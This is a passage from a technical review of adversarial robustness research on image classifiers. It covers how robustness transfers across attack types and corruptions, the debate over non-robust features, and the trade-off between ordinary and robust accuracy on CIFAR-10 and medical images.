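The constants σ and ρ limit how fast the output of g and the loss can change. The worst image in S also belongs to T, so its features and those of the worst image in T are on average at most V(h, T) apart. The classifier g can multiply that distance by at most σ, and the loss can then multiply the result by at most ρ.

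A developer who does not know T cannot compute V(h, T), but can reduce V(h, S) and hope that V(h, T) falls too. For a linear extractor, it is guaranteed to fall if S and T are balls in the same norm, because doubling the radius doubles the variation. For deep networks, the evidence is only empirical. Across 315 snapshots of CIFAR-10 networks, doubling the ℓ∞ radius multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. But when S was an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and T also included the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, the variation over T was up to about 16 times the variation over S, so low variation in a small ℓ2 ball is a weak guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks.

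The bound suggests adding a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

For the ℓ∞ network described earlier, the penalty raised accuracy at 12/255 from 28.1% to 33.7%. When the attacker could also make small local distortions of shape, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 18.6%. Against all the attacks together it rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. The network needed no extra defence against recolouring, which fooled it only on images where the ℓ∞ attack had already succeeded.

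Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose and that nobody has proved the link between the two variations for deep networks. Like the second term of TRADES, the penalty does not use the label.

### Better averages, very low worst cases

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ran the largest comparison of this kind at the time, testing 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. They too scored each defence by its accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained on that attack. The best defence averaged 67.76 over the 180 attacks, but no defence scored above 3.30 on its own worst attack. Since a network trained on the attack can't be more than 100% accurate, every defence's accuracy fell to 3.3% or less under some attack, while guessing at random would give 10%.

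A network's average and worst-case robustness across attacks can move in opposite directions. Longer perceptual adversarial training raised a network's average score but lowered its worst score, because the network became worse at resisting elastic attacks, which warp the picture. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average but left the worst score about the same. Larger networks did not reliably help either, although they do help inside a single norm ball. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist in general.

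Later work has not closed this gap. Talluri reports a difference of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks in 2026. He also describes a 2025 method that keeps training a network as new attacks appear. The method helps the network stay resistant to old attacks but does not guarantee resistance to attacks the network was not trained on.

### Blur, fog and noise

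Bad weather and poor cameras also change pictures, without any attacker. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested adversarial training on a version of CIFAR-10 with common corruptions at five levels of severity. Adversarial training improved accuracy under every kind of noise and many kinds of blur. It reduced accuracy under fog and contrast changes, and at the most severe contrast level it lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

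Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of broad, low-frequency waves, which carry gradual changes in brightness, and fine, high-frequency waves, which carry edges and texture. Noise adds a lot of fine detail compared with what a natural photograph contains, and blur removes fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast mostly alter the broad waves. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine waves and rely on broad ones, it should help with noise and blur but hurt with fog and changes in contrast.

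To test this, they added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

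The explanation does not predict the results for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have helped with real fog, but accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to achieve. In Kang and colleagues' tests, ℓ2 training substantially improved robustness to every unseen attack except fog. Varied data augmentation did better than adversarial training here, and one such method, AutoAugment, improved accuracy under nearly every corruption.

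### What this means for the toy problem

Robustness to small changes extends to changes that resemble the ones in training, such as a slightly larger radius, noise, and many kinds of blur and recolouring. It mostly does not extend to changes that move pixels or alter brightness across the whole picture, and it has not produced a network that withstands the worst attack against it. Min-max training as a method transfers better than the robustness it produces, but only to changes that a developer has thought to include. These results give some support for studying the norm ball as a toy problem, but not for treating a higher score on it as general progress.

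Existing results cannot show how much higher robust accuracy helps against other kinds of change, because the leading networks also differ in size, data and training method. Kang and colleagues came closest, but they varied the training radius, whereas the leaderboard's progress since 2017 has been at a fixed radius. A decisive experiment would take networks with the same design and similar ordinary accuracy, but with robust accuracies at 8/255 ranging from about 45% to 75%. It would attack them with several kinds of change that none had trained on, at strengths where people still give the original label, and count the images that each network classifies correctly under every attack. A comparison group would use the same amount of computation for data augmentation. If the share of such images rose with robust accuracy and exceeded the comparison group's, that would show that progress against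 small perturbations extends to other changes.

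## Do imperceptible patterns carry information, and what does ignoring them cost?

The bounded definition requires a classifier to ignore every pattern that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, so some of the ignored patterns may help predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they rely on real regularities in the data that people can't see.

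### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to be higher for class +1:

E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

A robust feature remains useful when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

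E[ min over δ in S of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could teach a network the right answers:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a wrong class, such as "frog".
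3. Find a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that makes the network answer "frog".
4. Label the altered image "frog", although people still see a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each image. In the other, they fixed it for each original class, so every dog was labelled "frog", every frog "horse" and so on. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

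| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the harder test, because everything people can see in the training images points to a wrong answer. A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would call every test dog a frog. The new network nevertheless labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

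In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to build training images that contained mainly the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced a partly robust network.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their networks scored 62.0% after training on random wrong labels and 33.4% after training on fixed ones. At 3/255, the network trained on the robust images had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Choosing the training images carefully can therefore provide some robustness, but much less than adversarial training.

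### The discussion in *Distill*

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited other researchers to examine the work and published six comments. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), every attempt to replicate the experiments succeeded, including those by two researchers who had been sceptical. The researchers disagreed about what the results meant.

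Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of visible features. When the wrong labels are random, the visible content of the training images is unrelated to the labels, so even a slight shift towards a frog's colours could make those colours predict the label "frog". Goh tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label set, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so some of the 63.3% comes from robust features. After training on the fixed-label set, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. The fixed-label result is therefore more reliable evidence for non-robust features.

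Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, and that the new network partly copies it.

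Ilyas and colleagues replied that this supports their view, because copying a network's features only helps on ordinary images if those features are useful there. For example, if the first network labels a horse on a green background a "frog", the new network can learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network without changing the predictions of ten similar networks. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran used them in the fixed-label experiment, the new network scored 2.5%. These perturbations evidently depended on quirks of one network and carried no information about the classes.

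The result also counts against Wallace's explanation. The wrong labels in Nakkiran's experiment matched the first network's answers too, but the new network did not learn to classify ordinary images from them.

Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD at 8/255 was weaker than the original result. The new network assigned ordinary images the correct label 23.7% of the time and the fixed wrong label 40.4%, so it had learned more from visible features than from the perturbations. With an ℓ2 bound, it assigned the correct label 33.2% of the time and the fixed wrong label 27.3%. How much a network relies on non-robust features evidently depends on the setting.

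*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) says the team's original claim was that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that removing a network's quirks will therefore not remove its vulnerability.

### Later tests

Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each successful attack on an ordinary network, they checked how much it changed the outputs of four other networks with the same design but different random starting points. At a radius of 1/255, about 64% of the attacks changed those outputs by less than a tenth of the typical difference in output between two ordinary images of the classes involved. At 8/255, the standard radius, only 0.2% did, so gradient attacks on this network at that radius almost always used patterns that similar networks had also learned.

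The patterns appear less useful outside supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts. Non-robust features did poorly there, while robust features were useful under both kinds of training. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

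*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images scored 59.24% on one set, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found, because the experiment did not use fixed labels.

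### Signal, noise or artefact

A pattern can predict a label without being a property of the thing in the picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that the debate has wrongly assumed that every pattern is either signal or noise. A pattern can also be an artefact, introduced by the process of recording or analysing the data. For example, a lens flare is useful for prediction because it shows where the light source is, but its appearance depends partly on the lens.

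Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald is also grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally well. Yet we expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped which similarities people notice, and that these instincts deserve some trust because they helped our ancestors survive.

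Quine's answer gives us a practical reason to trust human categories, but it doesn't show that other categories are useless. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that people can't. Buckner suggests that networks may predict how proteins fold by using patterns that are real but too complicated for people to grasp. So a pattern that people can't see may be real, though it could still be an artefact even if it predicts well.

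To tell them apart, Buckner recommends finding out how a pattern arises, checking whether very different methods detect it, and changing it to see what else changes.

The evidence from different methods is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on images altered using one of them. All five could learn from the perturbations, as we would expect if the patterns are in the data. But all five used supervised training, and Li and colleagues found the patterns much less useful without it.

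Buckner illustrates interventions with a migraine aura, a jagged shape in the visual field that flickering sunlight can trigger. During a stay in Germany, Buckner got one only when cycling through a certain forest on sunny days. The aura was a perfect sign of the forest, but medication that stopped it would not have changed the forest. With photographs, one could change how the picture is recorded without changing the object. Mouton and colleagues did something similar by adding noise, blur and compression to medical images. On most of the datasets, networks trained only on non-robust features then did barely better than guessing. This would make sense if the patterns were artefacts of recording, but blur can also destroy faint traces of real tissue.

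Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that these patterns arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by using overlapping directions for them. An attacker can then slightly activate many unrelated features, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the feature the attacker is targeting.

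Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that stored up to 100 features in 20 units. The network was more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when its features overlapped more, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They have only indirect evidence for real networks. If they are right, a perturbation carries information because it activates useful features, but the combination of features is an artefact of how the network overlaps them. Many perturbations fool several networks, so this explanation also requires different networks to overlap their features in similar ways.

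### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Many patterns that are of little use individually can add up to a feature that is very reliable but also fragile. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) shows how to build such a feature for CIFAR-10 frogs and trucks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had earlier used the same idea in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) to prove that the most accurate classifier can differ from the most robust one.

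In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. We can choose numbers as follows:

- One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of 900 weak features comes from a bell curve with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the sum of all 900 has a mean of 90y and a standard deviation of 30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

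Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. The strong feature can fall only from 1 to 0.8, so its sign does not change. But the attacker can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, which moves the mean of the sum from 90y to −90y.

| Classifier | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
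| Best combination of both signals | 99.95% | 0.6% |

No training method can avoid this conflict. After the attack, a typical example of class +1 has a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that look exactly like those of class −1. Unaltered examples of class −1 look the same in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is misleading. Because the two groups are indistinguishable, any classifier that labels one correctly will mislabel the other.

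Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on unaltered examples. Even if all its errors fall in the 5% where the strong feature is misleading, it gets only a fifth of that group wrong. It can therefore classify at most a fifth of the attacked typical examples correctly, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is e, robust accuracy is at most e × p/(1 − p).

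The conflict also depends on keeping the original label for attacked examples. Someone who knew the model and saw a typical attacked example would put the odds in favour of the other class at more than a million to one. The classifier's new answer is a mistake only if the label should follow the strong feature, which stands for what people see. But people using only that feature would disagree with 5% of the dataset's own labels. When people label a dataset by looking at the pictures, visible features must be enough to determine nearly every label, so the model may exaggerate how much accuracy a classifier loses by relying on them.

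### Whether the loss is inherent

The proof works only if the two classes overlap, as they do in this model. If classes are far enough apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and distances measured by Yang and colleagues suggest that training images from different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem for which a perfect and fully robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier instead.

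Nakkiran built an even simpler example. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could reverse its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network. The data contained no fragile pattern for the network to exploit, and Nakkiran attributes the fragility to overfitting on a limited sample with wrong labels. The effect requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

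A shortage of data can have a similar effect. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues analysed two classes drawn from Gaussian distributions in d dimensions. There, a single training example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for good robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of d. This is consistent with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose wide network correctly classified nearly all of its training images under attack but fewer than half of the test images.

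Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) instead blame the definition in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Let p(x) be the list of correct class probabilities for image x, f(x) the network's list, and D a measure of how much two lists differ. The usual robust error compares the network's answer on the altered image with the correct answer for the original:

E[ max over δ in S of D( p(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

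Pang and colleagues compare it with the correct answer for the altered image:

E[ max over δ in S of D( p(x + δ), f(x + δ) ) ]

They call the usual requirement local invariance, because the output must stay the same when the input is perturbed. They propose local equivariance instead, which requires the output to change whenever the correct output does. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 0.9 for a photograph and 0.7 after a perturbation makes it less clear. For the altered photograph, the target is still 0.9 under local invariance but 0.7 under local equivariance. A network that gives the correct probabilities everywhere has zero error under local equivariance, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. This is a version of the error-region test that Diochnos and colleagues describe, with probabilities in place of single labels.

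Nobody knows p(x + δ), so Pang and colleagues bound the new error using the triangle inequality:

D( p(x + δ), f(x + δ) ) ≤ D( p(x), f(x + δ) ) + D( p(x), p(x + δ) )

The last term does not depend on the network, so training only has to reduce the one before it. That term is the usual robust error, except that D must satisfy the triangle inequality, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence in TRADES does not. In practice, Pang and colleagues replace the divergence with a distance-based measure, such as squared error.

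RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network trained with the modified loss at 88.61% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.04% under attack. An earlier network of the same size, also trained with a million synthetic images, had 87.33% and 60.73%. With larger networks, the modified loss gave 89.01% and 63.35%, compared with 88.54% and 64.20% without it. The change slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images but did not consistently improve robustness.

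These scores don't test the new definition, because RobustBench uses the original label. The definition also doesn't specify how to choose p for altered images. If p follows the statistics of the dataset, the 99.95% classifier in the model above is ideal, even though an imperceptible change reverses its answers. If p follows human judgement, someone has to collect those judgements.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

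The drawback of robustness can mean the ordinary accuracy a network loses through robust training, or the gap between its ordinary and robust accuracy. Both have shrunk on CIFAR-10. The gap was 43 percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' method and is about 21 for Wu and colleagues' 2025 transformer.

The transformer's ordinary accuracy of 95.76% is also higher than many robustness papers report for undefended networks, but those networks are smaller and had far less training data. By 2020, the best networks with ordinary training had passed 99% after learning from huge outside image collections. Crawford and colleagues trained a smaller network of the same design both ways and found that adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%.

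The loss can be larger on medical images. Mouton and colleagues trained networks using TRADES with a perturbation bound of 4/255 and compared them with normally trained networks. "Corrupted" refers to images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

| Images | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Robust, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
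| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Robust networks, which ignore fragile patterns, scored more than ten points lower than standard networks on clean images and 21 to 33 points higher on corrupted ones. They did better on corrupted images in four of the five sets. Training the standard networks on corrupted images, which Mouton and colleagues did not do, might have narrowed the difference. The lower score on clean images is an average, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

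Robustness may also reduce privacy. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network. They trained a network to rely on non-robust features, the opposite of adversarial training, and the share of reconstructions that another network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%. Patterns that mean nothing to people are enough for a network to recognise a face but reveal little about what it looks like. The network also became more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

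### Where the cost comes from

Method, network size and the amount of training data explain most of the loss in ordinary accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. Since 2017, with the same labels and perturbation radius, the most robust networks have gained more than eight points in ordinary accuracy and about 31 in robust accuracy, so an inherent conflict in the dataset could not have caused the loss that later networks avoided.

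The definition of robustness accounts for part of the remaining gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. That gap is 20 points for the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and they roughly estimated that removing the images that no longer showed their original class raised robust accuracy by six points. Using the same radius for every image also lowers ordinary accuracy. When Balaji and colleagues gave each image its own radius, ordinary accuracy rose by more than four points, with no loss of accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

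It is much less certain how much accuracy is lost because some useful patterns in the data are inherently fragile. The relabelling experiments prove that such patterns exist, but not that a classifier needs them, since visible features might support the same answers. On CIFAR-10 they seem to be largely replaceable, although the best robust network still fails under attack on about a fifth of the images it normally gets right, and it may be using fragile patterns there. They could matter more on medical images, because a diagnosis can depend on fine texture. Mouton and colleagues used small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images, so their ten-point losses could also come from a lack of capacity or data.
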